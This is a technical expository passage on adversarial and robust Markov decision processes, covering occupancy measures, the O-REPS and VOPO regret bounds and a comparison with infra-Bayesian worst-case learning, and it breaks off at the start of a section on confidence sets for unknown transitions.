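# Adversarial and robust Markov decision processes, and how they compare with infra-Bayesian credal sets

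## Markov decision processes and what an adversary can be allowed to choose

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions. Each decision earns a reward and changes the situation for the next one, partly by chance. Operations researchers developed the model in the late 1940s and the 1950s, often to manage inventories. It now underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

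The textbook theory assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities stay the same, so a planner who knows them can compute the best course of action. Three lines of research relax parts of that assumption. In adversarial MDPs, the rewards can change arbitrarily from one round to the next. In robust MDPs, the rewards are fixed, but the planner is given only a set of possible transition probabilities. Infra-Bayesianism, the newest of the three, uses sets of whole environments, which need not be MDPs. All three seek guarantees that hold in the worst case, which they model as the choice of an adversary that some authors call Nature or Murphy.

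### The model

An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function $r$, a transition kernel $P$ and a rule for the starting state. In state $s$ the learner picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) also lets the reward depend on the next state. If the kernel is known, this adds no generality, because one can replace the reward by its average over next states. If the kernel is uncertain, the replacement can fail, because the average depends on the kernel.

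A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. It is deterministic if it never randomises. A history-dependent policy may use everything the learner has seen and done so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Every stationary policy is therefore a Markov policy, and every Markov policy counts as history-dependent.

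There are two common ways to add up rewards. In an episodic problem the learner plays a fixed number of steps $H$, then starts afresh, and the value of a policy is its expected total reward over one episode. One computes it backwards from the end, as Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026), in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, do:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

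where the value after the last step is zero. In their setup each step has its own separate states, so the state already tells the learner what time it is.

In a discounted problem the process never ends, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one today, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$R(\pi,P) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

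One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance, at every step, that the process stops for good.

The best achievable discounted value from each state solves the Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

This equation has exactly one solution. If we put two guesses for $v$ into the right-hand side, the largest gap between the results is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between the guesses. Repeating the step therefore makes any guess converge to the solution, a method known as value iteration. Choosing a maximising action for each state, using this solution, then gives an optimal policy. That policy is stationary, deterministic and optimal from every starting state, and no history-dependent policy beats it. Much of the theory of robust MDPs is about which of these properties still hold when the kernel is uncertain.

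A machine with two states, working and broken, serves as an example. While it works, the operator can run it hard, for a reward of 1 and a probability $q$ that it breaks, or gently, for a reward of 0.75 and no risk. A broken machine earns nothing for one step and then works again. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$, and suppose the operator always runs it hard. Then $v(\text{broken}) = 0.9\,v(\text{working})$, and

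$$v(\text{working}) = 1 + 0.9\,[\,0.8\,v(\text{working}) + 0.2 \times 0.9\,v(\text{working})\,] = 1 + 0.882\,v(\text{working}),$$

which gives about 8.47 for the working state and 7.63 for the broken one. Running gently for one step and hard ever after would earn $0.75 + 0.9 \times 8.47$, or about 8.38. That is less than 8.47, so these values satisfy the Bellman equation and running hard is optimal. Running gently forever would earn only $0.75/(1-0.9) = 7.5$.

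Here the learner always maximises rewards. Many papers, including most infra-Bayesian ones, have the learner minimise losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. Both conventions give the same optimal policies, because adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which policies are best. A minimax rule for losses is therefore the same as a maximin rule for rewards.

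### Known odds, unknown odds and the case for a guarantee

With $q = 0.2$, the operator cannot tell when the machine will break but does know the odds. The operator may instead know only that $q$ lies between 0.2 and 0.5, with no probabilities over the values in that range. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) follows decision analysts in calling the first case "uncertainty" and the second "ambiguity". Researchers who study robust MDPs generally have not adopted this wording, and call the set of possible kernels an uncertainty set.

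A Bayesian operator deals with the second case by putting a prior probability on each value of $q$ and maximising the average. If the prior gives equal weight to 0.2 and 0.5, running hard averages about 7.69, which beats the 7.5 from running gently. An operator who wants a guarantee compares the worst cases instead. Running hard earns about 6.90 when $q = 0.5$, which is less than 7.5, so this operator runs gently. No policy can guarantee more than 7.5, because none earns more than that when $q = 0.5$.

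The Bayesian's choice depends on the prior, while the worst-case choice depends only on the range of $q$. Between these two policies, the Bayesian chooses running gently once the weight on $q = 0.2$ falls below about 0.38, and the operator may have no good reason to prefer a weight of 0.5 to one of 0.3.

The early paper *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) treated both a game against an adversary and a Bayesian version of the same problem, and used the game to help solve the Bayesian version. The best guaranteed value is a lower bound on the value a Bayesian can expect, and the value under the most favourable kernel is an upper bound. In the machine example, these bounds are 7.5 and 8.47.

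Iyengar prefers the guarantee because people usually estimate transition probabilities from past data and then plan as if the estimates were exact, although the optimal policy can be quite sensitive to small errors in them. A planner who allows for every kernel consistent with the data gets a policy that earns at least its worst-case value whenever the true kernel is among them.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who started infra-Bayesianism, were worried about a different problem. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from nonrealizability, in which a Bayesian learner gives no weight to the true hypothesis. More data may not help such a learner, which can become confident in a false hypothesis. A set of environments can describe the part of the world that the learner understands and leave the rest open.

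If $q$ is in fact 0.2, the cautious operator gives up almost a full point of value in exchange for its guarantee. A set that is too large can also make every policy look equally bad. Iyengar warns that an adversary is not always an appropriate model of ignorance. Whether it is appropriate depends a good deal on what the adversary is allowed to do.

### What the adversary chooses

The mildest adversary controls only the rewards. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) assumes that the learner knows the kernel, which is fixed, while the reward function may change at every step. In one example, a shopkeeper can model customers' demand but not the outside forces that move prices and storage costs. In later work, such as that of Schlisselberg and colleagues, the rewards change between episodes. Here, "adversarial MDP" means this episodic version.

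In a robust MDP the adversary picks the kernel from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and the planner solves

$$\sup_\pi \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P).$$

An adversary that controls the kernel, and not just the rewards, can affect which states the learner reaches and so which rewards are available later. The shape of $\mathcal{P}$ matters as much as its size. Most of the tractable theory assumes rectangularity, which means roughly that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others. Some models let the adversary control both the kernel and the rewards. In *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013), the adversary picks a new kernel and a new loss function in every round.

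An infra-Bayesian adversary picks a whole environment, a rule that gives the distribution of the next observation for every history and action. Because the rule can depend on the past, the machine's risk of breaking might depend on how often the operator has run it hard since the last breakdown, or a rival might respond to the operator's earlier actions. Brittany Gelb's introduction to the subject, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, builds its hypotheses from credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. It also covers a version closer to an MDP, in which each state and action has a credal set of distributions over next states.

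### When it chooses and what it has seen

The order of the two operations in the robust problem determines what the adversary knows. As Iyengar explains, the decision maker commits to a policy, and the adversary sees it before choosing the probabilities. The adversary knows the policy but not how the chance events will turn out.

Models differ in how often the adversary chooses. Even-Dar and colleagues describe two that Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui studied, one in which Nature fixes a single kernel at the start and one in which it picks again at every step. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call these static and dynamic uncertainty. The difference can matter because the learner may be able to find out something about a kernel that doesn't change.

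Models also differ in whether the adversary sees the learner's latest action before it moves. Suppose one action leads to a good state with probability $x$ and the other with probability $1-x$, and the adversary may choose any $x$ from 0.1 to 0.9. If it sees the action, it can reduce the probability of the good state to 0.1 whichever action the learner takes. If it doesn't, the learner can choose between the actions by tossing a fair coin and reach the good state with probability 0.5, whatever $x$ is. Suilen and colleagues point out that authors often leave this assumption unstated, although it affects both the optimal policy and its value.

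Work on adversarial MDPs often assumes an oblivious adversary, whose choices do not depend on the learner's past actions, as if it had chosen every reward function before play began. An adaptive adversary reacts to those actions. This makes even comparing the learner with another policy awkward, because the adversary would have chosen different rewards if the learner had behaved differently.

### What the learner is compared with

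In a robust MDP, the measure of a policy is its worst-case value itself. This works because the uncertainty set limits the adversary. The machine breaks with probability at most 0.5, so the worst-case value of 7.5 is informative. If the adversary could choose the rewards freely, it could set them all to zero. Every policy would then have a worst-case value of zero, and this measure would not distinguish good policies from bad ones.

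Even-Dar and colleagues therefore aim for low hindsight regret rather than a high total reward. Hindsight regret is the gap between the learner's total and that of the best fixed policy, chosen after the fact. If all the rewards are zero, the best fixed policy also earns nothing, so the regret is zero. Low regret does not guarantee a high total reward, and a fixed policy can be a weak benchmark when the rewards swing back and forth.

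Infra-Bayesian learning theory needs to combine learning with worst-case planning. The learner has to learn which of several sets of environments is the right one, but it still assumes the worst environment within that set. Its benchmark is the best worst-case value it could have secured had it known the right set from the start. Its maximin regret is its shortfall from this benchmark over many rounds. This regret can be negative if the actual environment is more favorable than the worst in the set.

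### The three lines of work in time

Robust MDPs go back to Satia and Lave in 1973 but became an active field only in the 2000s. Iyengar's 2002 report was published in a journal as Iyengar (2005), the same year as a paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui, who had independently reached some of the same results. Iyengar took the idea of rectangularity from economists who study decision makers with more than one prior. In that literature, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave axioms for maximising the minimum expected utility over a set of priors, and the infra-Bayesian decision rule has the same form. Adversarial MDPs came out of online learning, the study of prediction and decision against arbitrary sequences of data. Even-Dar and colleagues first presented their model in a conference paper, *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, and published the full version in 2009. In November 2026, Schlisselberg and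 colleagues narrowed the gap between the best known regret and the theoretical limit when the learner does not know the kernel, but they did not close it. Kosoy and Appel began publishing on infra-Bayesianism in 2020, mostly in online posts, and they now send newcomers to Gelb's sequence.

These fields use overlapping terms in different ways. Even-Dar and colleagues write "online MDP" for an MDP with changing rewards, and Iyengar writes "ambiguous MDP" for a robust one. The most confusing term is "adversarial MDP", which in Grand-Clément's notes and some other texts on robust MDPs means the adversary's own planning problem. The learner's policy is fixed, the adversary's actions are the permitted transition probabilities in each state, and its reward is minus the learner's. This is a single ordinary MDP that stays the same from one episode to the next, and solving it gives the worst kernel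 for the fixed policy.

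## Regret when the rewards change every episode

In an episodic adversarial MDP, only the rewards change from one episode to the next. A commuter who crosses the same town every morning is in roughly this position, because the delays change daily but the roads do not.

### The protocol

Before play begins, the adversary fixes reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$, one for each of $K$ episodes. In episode $k$ the learner, who knows the kernel $P$, picks a policy $\pi_k$ and follows it for $H$ steps from a fixed starting state $s_1$. With full information, the learner then sees the whole function $r_k$, as if the commuter read a report on every road in town that evening. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the $H$ rewards on the path it took. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays.)

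As before, each step has a separate set of states, and $S$ is the total number of states across all steps. The numerical examples below use $H=10$ steps, $A=4$ actions, $K=10{,}000$ episodes and $S=100$ states (one starting state and eleven states for each of the nine later steps).

With $V_k^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under the rewards $r_k$, starting from $s_1$, the hindsight regret is

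$$\mathrm{Regret}_K = \max_\pi \sum_{k=1}^K V_k^\pi - \sum_{k=1}^K V_k^{\pi_k}.$$

An adversary that fixes its rewards in advance may still know the learner's algorithm. In *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition* (Jin and Luo, 2020), only the learner's random draws are hidden from the adversary. The learner therefore has to randomise. For example, suppose a learner with a deterministic rule faces one state with two actions. The adversary can work out each choice beforehand and assign reward 0 to that action and 1 to the other. The learner then earns nothing in $K$ episodes, while always taking one of the two actions would have earned at least $K/2$.

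The adversary may instead be adaptive. *Bias no more* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of routing in a wireless network, where an attacker can respond to the routes chosen so far. The regret formula then evaluates the fixed policy on the rewards that actually occurred, rather than those the adversary would have chosen in response to that policy.

### Why the comparator is one fixed policy

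Suppose again that there is one state with two actions, and that a fair coin decides in each episode which action pays 1 and which pays 0. Every algorithm earns $K/2$ on average. A comparator that could switch actions every episode would earn $K$, so every algorithm would have an average regret of $K/2$ against it, and we couldn't use regret to tell which algorithm is better. The better of the two fixed actions earns only about $0.4\sqrt{K}$ more than $K/2$ on average, through luck. With 10,000 episodes, the regret is about 40 against the better fixed action and 5,000 against the switching comparator.

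The example also shows that no algorithm can keep its hindsight regret below order $\sqrt K$. A guarantee of that order is still useful, because the average regret per episode goes to zero as $K$ grows.

*Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses an intermediate benchmark, a sequence of policies that may change, and proves guarantees for a modified version of the O-REPS algorithm described below. Such guarantees must weaken as the policies in the benchmark change more often, since the coin example rules out a good guarantee against a comparator that switches freely.

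### Occupancy measures

The learner could treat each policy as an expert and use a standard algorithm for learning from expert advice if there were only a few policies, but there are $A^S$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{60}$ in the example. Even-Dar and colleagues point out that keeping a weight for each is infeasible, and that the resulting regret bound would grow with the square root of the number of states.

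One could instead try to improve the policy's action probabilities directly, but value is not linear in them. Suppose an episode has two steps, the only reward is 1 for taking action $a$ at both, and the policy takes $a$ with probability $p$ at each step. Its value is $p^2$. Averaging the action probabilities of the policies $p=0$ and $p=1$ gives $p=1/2$, which has value 1/4, whereas the average of the two policies' values is 1/2.

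Zimin and Neu (2013), in *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, get around this by describing a policy through its occupancy measure,

$$q^\pi(s,a) = \Pr(\text{the learner visits } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ there} \mid P,\pi).$$

(From here on, $q$ stands for an occupancy measure and no longer for the machine's risk of breaking.) Every occupancy measure is nonnegative and satisfies the flow constraints

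$$\sum_a q(s_1,a)=1, \qquad \sum_a q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a') \ \text{ for every later state } s.$$

The second constraint requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there from the previous step. Together, the constraints imply that the entries for each step add up to 1, so all the entries add up to $H$.

Conversely, every nonnegative $q$ that satisfies the constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy, namely

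$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_b q(s,b)}.$$

In a state that $q$ never reaches, this formula is undefined, but there the choice of action makes no difference.

The constraints are linear, so the occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided convex set, which we can call $\Delta$. Value is linear on it:

$$V_k^\pi = \sum_{s,a} q^\pi(s,a)\,r_k(s,a) = \langle q^\pi, r_k\rangle.$$

In the two-step example, suppose the learner can reach a state $s_2$ only by taking $a$ at the first step. The value is then the entry $q(s_2,a)$. The product $p^2$ is now inside the map from policies to occupancy measures, which the learner can compute because it knows $P$.

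Writing $q_k$ for the occupancy measure of $\pi_k$, the regret becomes

$$\mathrm{Regret}_K = \max_{q\in\Delta}\sum_{k=1}^K \langle q-q_k,\,r_k\rangle.$$

This is an online linear optimisation problem. In each round the learner picks a point in a fixed convex set and the adversary picks a linear function to score it. In the example, the learner works with points that have 400 coordinates instead of with $10^{60}$ weights.

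By the same formula, the comparator (the best fixed policy) maximises $\langle q,\sum_k r_k\rangle$, so it is optimal for an ordinary MDP whose reward is the average of all the $r_k$. A linear function on a polytope is greatest at some corner, and the corners here correspond to deterministic policies, so the comparator can always be deterministic, although the learner needs to randomise.

Much of this requires only that the objective be convex. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) uses occupancy measures for objectives that are convex but not linear, such as the largest of several expected losses or a penalty for risk.

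### O-REPS

An adversary can easily exploit a learner who always plays the best policy for the previous episode's rewards, as the two-action example shows. O-REPS, the algorithm of Zimin and Neu, moves towards such a policy in small steps. It is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that trade off the latest loss against the distance from the current point. The proof is simplest with losses $\ell_k = 1-r_k$. Every policy's reward and loss add up to $H$ in each episode, so the regret is the same as with rewards.

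The measure of distance is relative entropy,

$$D(q\,\|\,q') = \sum_{s,a}\Big[q(s,a)\ln\frac{q(s,a)}{q'(s,a)} - q(s,a)+q'(s,a)\Big],$$

which is zero if the two measures are equal and large if $q$ often visits pairs that $q'$ rarely visits. After each episode the learner moves to

$$q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{q\in\Delta}\big\{\eta\,\langle q,\ell_k\rangle + D(q\,\|\,q_k)\big\},$$

where the learning rate $\eta>0$ sets the size of the step. The name is short for "online relative entropy policy search". An earlier method for reinforcement learning by Peters and colleagues, REPS, put a hard limit on the relative entropy where O-REPS has a penalty.

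The learner can compute the update in two stages. It first ignores the flow constraints and reduces each entry according to its loss:

$$\tilde q_{k+1}(s,a) = q_k(s,a)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_k(s,a)}.$$

It then projects the result back onto $\Delta$ by finding the occupancy measure $q$ with the smallest $D(q\,\|\,\tilde q_{k+1})$. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier $v(s)$ for each flow constraint gives

$$q_{k+1}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z_h}\,q_k(s,a)\exp\Big(v(s)-\eta\,\ell_k(s,a)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big),$$

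where $Z_h$ makes the entries for step $h$ add up to 1. The exponent measures how far $v$ is from satisfying a Bellman equation for the scaled losses. Finding $v$ takes one unconstrained convex minimisation per episode, with about one unknown per state.

To bound the regret, take any fixed $q$ in $\Delta$. The definitions of $D$ and $\tilde q_{k+1}$ give

$$D(q\,\|\,q_k)-D(q\,\|\,\tilde q_{k+1}) = \sum_{s,a}q_k(s,a)\big(1-e^{-\eta\ell_k(s,a)}\big)-\eta\,\langle q,\ell_k\rangle.$$

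Since $1-e^{-x}\ge x-x^2$ for $x\ge 0$, it follows that

$$\langle q_k-q,\ell_k\rangle \le \frac{D(q\,\|\,q_k)-D(q\,\|\,\tilde q_{k+1})}{\eta}+\eta\sum_{s,a}q_k(s,a)\,\ell_k(s,a)^2.$$

Projecting onto a convex set that contains $q$ cannot increase the relative entropy from $q$, so we may replace $\tilde q_{k+1}$ by $q_{k+1}$. When we add up the episodes, the relative entropies cancel in pairs, except for the first and the last. The last sum is at most $H$ in each episode, because losses are at most 1. This leaves

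$$\mathrm{Regret}_K \le \frac{D(q\,\|\,q_1)}{\eta}+\eta HK \le \frac{H\ln(SA/H)}{\eta}+\eta HK.$$

Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{\ln(SA/H)/K}$ makes the two terms equal and gives Zimin and Neu's bound,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_K \le 2H\sqrt{K\ln(SA/H)}.$$

The bound on $D(q\,\|\,q_1)$ depends on where the learner starts. Zimin and Neu start with the uniform policy, but $D(q\,\|\,q_1)$ can then exceed the bound used in the proof. Suppose a combination lock has ten steps, only one of four actions is right at each step, and a single mistake leads to a dead end. The uniform policy takes the right actions for the first $h$ steps with probability $4^{-h}$, so $D(q\,\|\,q_1)$ for the policy that opens the lock is $(1+2+\dots+10)\ln 4$, or about 76, while the bound in the proof is $10\ln 40$, or about 37. Starting from the occupancy measure with the greatest entropy fixes this, because $D(q\,\|\,q_1)$ is then at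 most $H\ln(SA/H)$ for every occupancy measure $q$. *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path with Adversarial Costs and Known Transition* (2020) starts its variant of O-REPS this way.

In the numerical example, $SA/H=40$ and $\ln 40\approx 3.69$. The bound is $20\sqrt{36{,}900}$, or about 3,840 over all 10,000 episodes. That averages 0.38 per episode, and the learner can earn at most 10 in each. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound would be ten times as large, but the average per episode would fall to about 0.04. The bound depends on the number of states only through a logarithm, so doubling that number to 200 raises the bound by about 9%.

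### When the learner sees only its own path

With bandit feedback the learner does not know most of $\ell_k$, but it can estimate it. Zimin and Neu use the importance-weighted estimate

$$\hat\ell_k(s,a) = \frac{\ell_k(s,a)}{q_k(s,a)}\ \text{ if the path included } (s,a), \qquad \hat\ell_k(s,a)=0\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

The learner can compute $q_k(s,a)$ because it knows the kernel. The path includes the pair with that probability, so the estimate is right on average, but it can be very noisy. If the learner visits a pair once in 100 episodes and the pair's loss is always 1, the estimate is 100 in one episode and 0 in the other 99, with a variance of 99. In general, the expected square of the estimate is $\ell_k(s,a)^2/q_k(s,a)$.

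O-REPS copes with this because the proof multiplies each squared loss by $q_k(s,a)$, which cancels the denominator. In expectation, the last term of the bound becomes at most $\eta SAK$ instead of $\eta HK$, and a new choice of $\eta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}_K] \le 2\sqrt{HSAK\ln(SA/H)}.$$

In the example this is about 24,300, or 2.4 per episode. Seeing only the rewards along the path therefore multiplies the regret bound by $\sqrt{SA/H}$, or about 6.3. An earlier bound by Neu and colleagues required every policy to visit every state with at least some probability $\alpha>0$. O-REPS does not need this condition, which fails on a road map because choosing one road means not being on another.

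Using losses instead of rewards matters more here than it did with full information. The inequality in the proof holds for any nonnegative $x$, but the corresponding inequality for rewards would need the scaled estimates to stay small. Setting unseen losses to zero also makes untried actions look good, which encourages the learner to try them.

An algorithm with low expected regret can still have high regret on some runs. Lee and colleagues note that Exp3, a classic bandit algorithm with nearly optimal expected regret, has a constant probability of regret proportional to the number of rounds. Researchers therefore also prove bounds that hold with high probability, which is the standard way to handle an adaptive adversary. Most add a small constant to the denominator of the estimate, which reduces its variance but introduces a slight bias. Lee and colleagues keep the unbiased estimate and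 raise an action's learning rate whenever its probability falls far enough, so that the learner can return to it quickly if it improves.

An algorithm can guard against an adversary and still have low regret when there isn't one. Jin and Luo replace the entropy in this kind of algorithm with a different regulariser. Their algorithm's regret grows like $\log K$ if the losses in each episode are independent draws from one distribution, and like $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, if the losses are adversarial. The proof of the logarithmic rate assumes a unique best action in every state, but Jin and Luo suspect this assumption is unnecessary.

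### A separate learner in every state

Even-Dar and colleagues had taken another route, which avoids optimising over the polytope. They put a separate expert-advice algorithm in every state, with the actions as its experts. The question is what payoff to give each action. The immediate reward won't do, because an action can pay well now and lead somewhere bad. They use the action's long-run value under the learner's current policy, which in the episodic setting is

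$$Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k^{\pi_k}(s').$$

The justification is the performance-difference identity. For any policy $\pi^*$,

$$V_k^{\pi^*}-V_k^{\pi_k} = \sum_s q^{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi_k(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_k(s,a),$$

where $q^{\pi^*}(s)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ visits $s$. To prove it, start in $s_1$ and split the difference in value into two parts. One is the gain from using $\pi^*$ for a single step and $\pi_k$ afterwards. The other is the difference in value from the next state onwards, averaged over where $\pi^*$ leads. Splitting the second part again at each later step gives the formula.

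The comparator and the kernel are fixed, so the weights $q^{\pi^*}(s)$ do not depend on $k$, and we can sum over the episodes separately for each state. The regret of the whole MDP is therefore a weighted sum of the regrets of ordinary expert problems, one per state, and it is small if each of those regrets is small. This argument would fail if the comparator changed every episode.

A common choice for the algorithm in each state is exponential weights, also known as Hedge:

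$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)}.$$

Its regret in one state is at most $\ln A/\eta$ plus $\eta$ times the sum of the variances of $Q_k(s,a)$ over the learner's choice of action, provided that $\eta Q_k$ stays between 0 and 1. The comparator's visit probabilities add up to $H$, so the identity gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}_K \le \frac{H\ln A}{\eta}+\eta\sum_{k}\sum_s q^{\pi^*}(s)\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)}\big(Q_k(s,a)\big).$$

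Each $Q_k$ is at most $H$, so the double sum is at most of order $H^3K$, and the best $\eta$ gives a regret of order $H^2\sqrt{K\ln A}$. Ignoring logarithms, this is a factor of $H$ worse than O-REPS, but it doesn't depend on the number of states at all. Even-Dar and colleagues proved the analogous result for a process that never restarts, with the process's mixing time in place of $H$.

### Whose visits count

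The double sum ought to be smaller. By the law of total variance, the variance of the learner's total reward in an episode is the sum of the contributions from each random action and each random transition. Schlisselberg and colleagues use this to show that

$$\sum_s q^{\pi_k}(s)\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)}\big(Q_k(s,a)\big)\le H^2.$$

If this inequality could be used directly in the regret bound, the double sum would be at most $H^2K$ and the regret would be of order $\sqrt{H^3K\ln A}$. It can't, because it weights each state by how often the learner visits it, whereas the regret bound uses the comparator's visits. A state that the learner reaches once in 1,000 episodes and the comparator reaches in every episode has little weight in the inequality but full weight in the regret bound.

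Bandit feedback makes the mismatch much worse, because the variance of the estimates is then roughly proportional to $1/q_k(s,a)$. This factor cancels when the variance is weighted by the learner's visits, as it did for O-REPS, but weighting by the comparator's visits leaves the ratio $q^{\pi^*}(s,a)/q_k(s,a)$, which can be arbitrarily large. Many earlier analyses assumed that this ratio was bounded.

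Luo, Wei and Lee (2021), in *Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, remove the mismatch by paying the learner a bonus for visiting such states. Let $b_k(s,a)$ be the troublesome error term, and let $V^\pi(b_k)$ be its expected total along the path of policy $\pi$. The usual analysis shows that the regret is at most a small term plus $\sum_k V^{\pi^*}(b_k)$. Now run the same algorithm with rewards $r_k+b_k$, and suppose for the moment that the analysis still holds:

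$$\sum_k\Big[V_k^{\pi^*}+V^{\pi^*}(b_k)-V_k^{\pi_k}-V^{\pi_k}(b_k)\Big]\le \text{small}+\sum_k V^{\pi^*}(b_k).$$

The comparator's bonus appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Regret}_K\le\text{small}+\sum_k V^{\pi_k}(b_k).$$

Only the learner's own visits now matter. The bonus is large exactly where the learner rarely goes, so its expected total stays small.

The catch is that a bonus changes the payoffs in every state, which adds error and so calls for a larger bonus. Luo and colleagues handle this circularity with a "dilated" bonus, which gives slightly more weight to later steps:

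$$B_k(s,a)=b_k(s,a)+\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[B_k(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the learner's action there. The bonus in each step is then large enough to pay for the error in the following one, including the error that the bonuses themselves cause. Over a whole episode the extra factors multiply to at most $(1+1/H)^H<3$, so the learner's bonus term grows by no more than a factor of 3. With this device they obtained regret of order $\sqrt K$ even for bandit feedback and unknown transitions, where the previous rate for this type of algorithm was $K^{2/3}$.

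Schlisselberg and colleagues avoid the circularity altogether. Their algorithm, VOPO, uses the bonus

$$b_k(s)=\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)}\Big(Q_k(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,B_k(s')\Big),$$

where $B_k(s')$ is the expected total of the bonuses from $s'$ onwards. The bonus is the same for every action in a state, so adding it does not change the variance there. Suppose two equally likely actions have long-run values of 4 and 6. Their variance is 1, and if both values rise by 2 it is still 1. Their average square, which plays the role of the variance in the analysis of Luo and colleagues, rises from 26 to 50. Only later bonuses affect $b_k(s)$, and the learner can compute them all by working backwards from the end of the episode.

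The bonus now equals the error term exactly, and the comparator's share of it cancels in full. What remains is the learner's own bonus, which is at most $6\eta H^2$ per episode by the variance inequality and a further argument that keeps the bonuses themselves under control. The result is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_K\le\frac{H\ln A}{\eta}+6\eta H^2K,$$

which is of order $\sqrt{H^3K\ln A}$ for a suitable $\eta$. In the numerical example, the learning rate that Schlisselberg and colleagues choose gives a guarantee of about 20,800, compared with 3,840 for O-REPS. Part of that gap comes from the constant 6 and from a cap on $\eta$ that the proof needs, and part of it is a real difference in rates.

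### The bounds with known transitions

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. $S$ counts the states of all the steps together.

| Method | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| O-REPS (Zimin and Neu) | $H\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ |
| Learner in every state, before 2026 (Even-Dar and colleagues; Luo and colleagues) | $H^2\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ |
| VOPO (Schlisselberg and colleagues) | $\sqrt{H^3K}$ | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ |
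| Lower bound | $H\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ |

Some papers count only the states available at each step, so they write the same rates differently. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback* (Dai, Luo and Chen, 2022) uses this convention and lists the bandit rate of O-REPS as $H\sqrt{SAK}$. In the numerical example, with about 10 states per step and 100 in all, both formulas give roughly 6,300. The paper's algorithm adds random noise to the estimated losses and then solves an ordinary planning problem. It is easier to implement than O-REPS, and its bandit rate matches that of VOPO.

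O-REPS is therefore optimal up to logarithms under both kinds of feedback. With full information, Schlisselberg and colleagues also settle nearly all of the logarithm. They build an MDP that begins with a tree, in which every sequence of actions leads to its own branch, and pays each branch's reward over the remaining steps. The learner then faces an ordinary expert problem with as many experts as branches, and its regret is at least of order

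$$H\sqrt{K\,\min\{H\ln A,\ \ln(SA/H)\}}.$$

O-REPS matches this bound when the second term is smaller. The first term is smaller only if there are more than $A^{H-1}$ states per step on average (262,144 in the example), and in that case VOPO matches the bound.

Outside that case, VOPO is still a factor of about $\sqrt H$ from the optimum, and Schlisselberg and colleagues show why a better analysis alone may not close the gap. Suppose the first half of an episode consists of separate small decisions, and the reward in the second half depends on a single decision worth about $H$. The small decisions need a high learning rate, while the large one needs a low rate. Any rate shared by all states gives regret of order $\sqrt{H^3K}$, so closing the gap probably involves rates that differ between states.

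Closing this gap would matter little if the learner always knew the kernel, since O-REPS already does better in that case. But the best current method for unknown transitions with full information needs a learner whose policy at each step depends only on what happens at later steps. This rules out O-REPS, whose projection ties all the steps of an episode together, but VOPO can be used because it works backwards.

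## Unknown transitions and transitions chosen by an adversary

O-REPS and VOPO both use the kernel to calculate how often a policy visits each state and how much reward it collects. If the kernel is the same in every episode but unknown, the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from its own paths. It therefore has to explore even with full information, which reveals the reward for every state and action after each episode but not where the actions lead.

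### Confidence sets

For every pair $(s,a)$ the learner counts its visits $N(s,a)$ and the number $M(s,a,s')$ of those visits that led to $s'$. The observed frequencies form the empirical kernel

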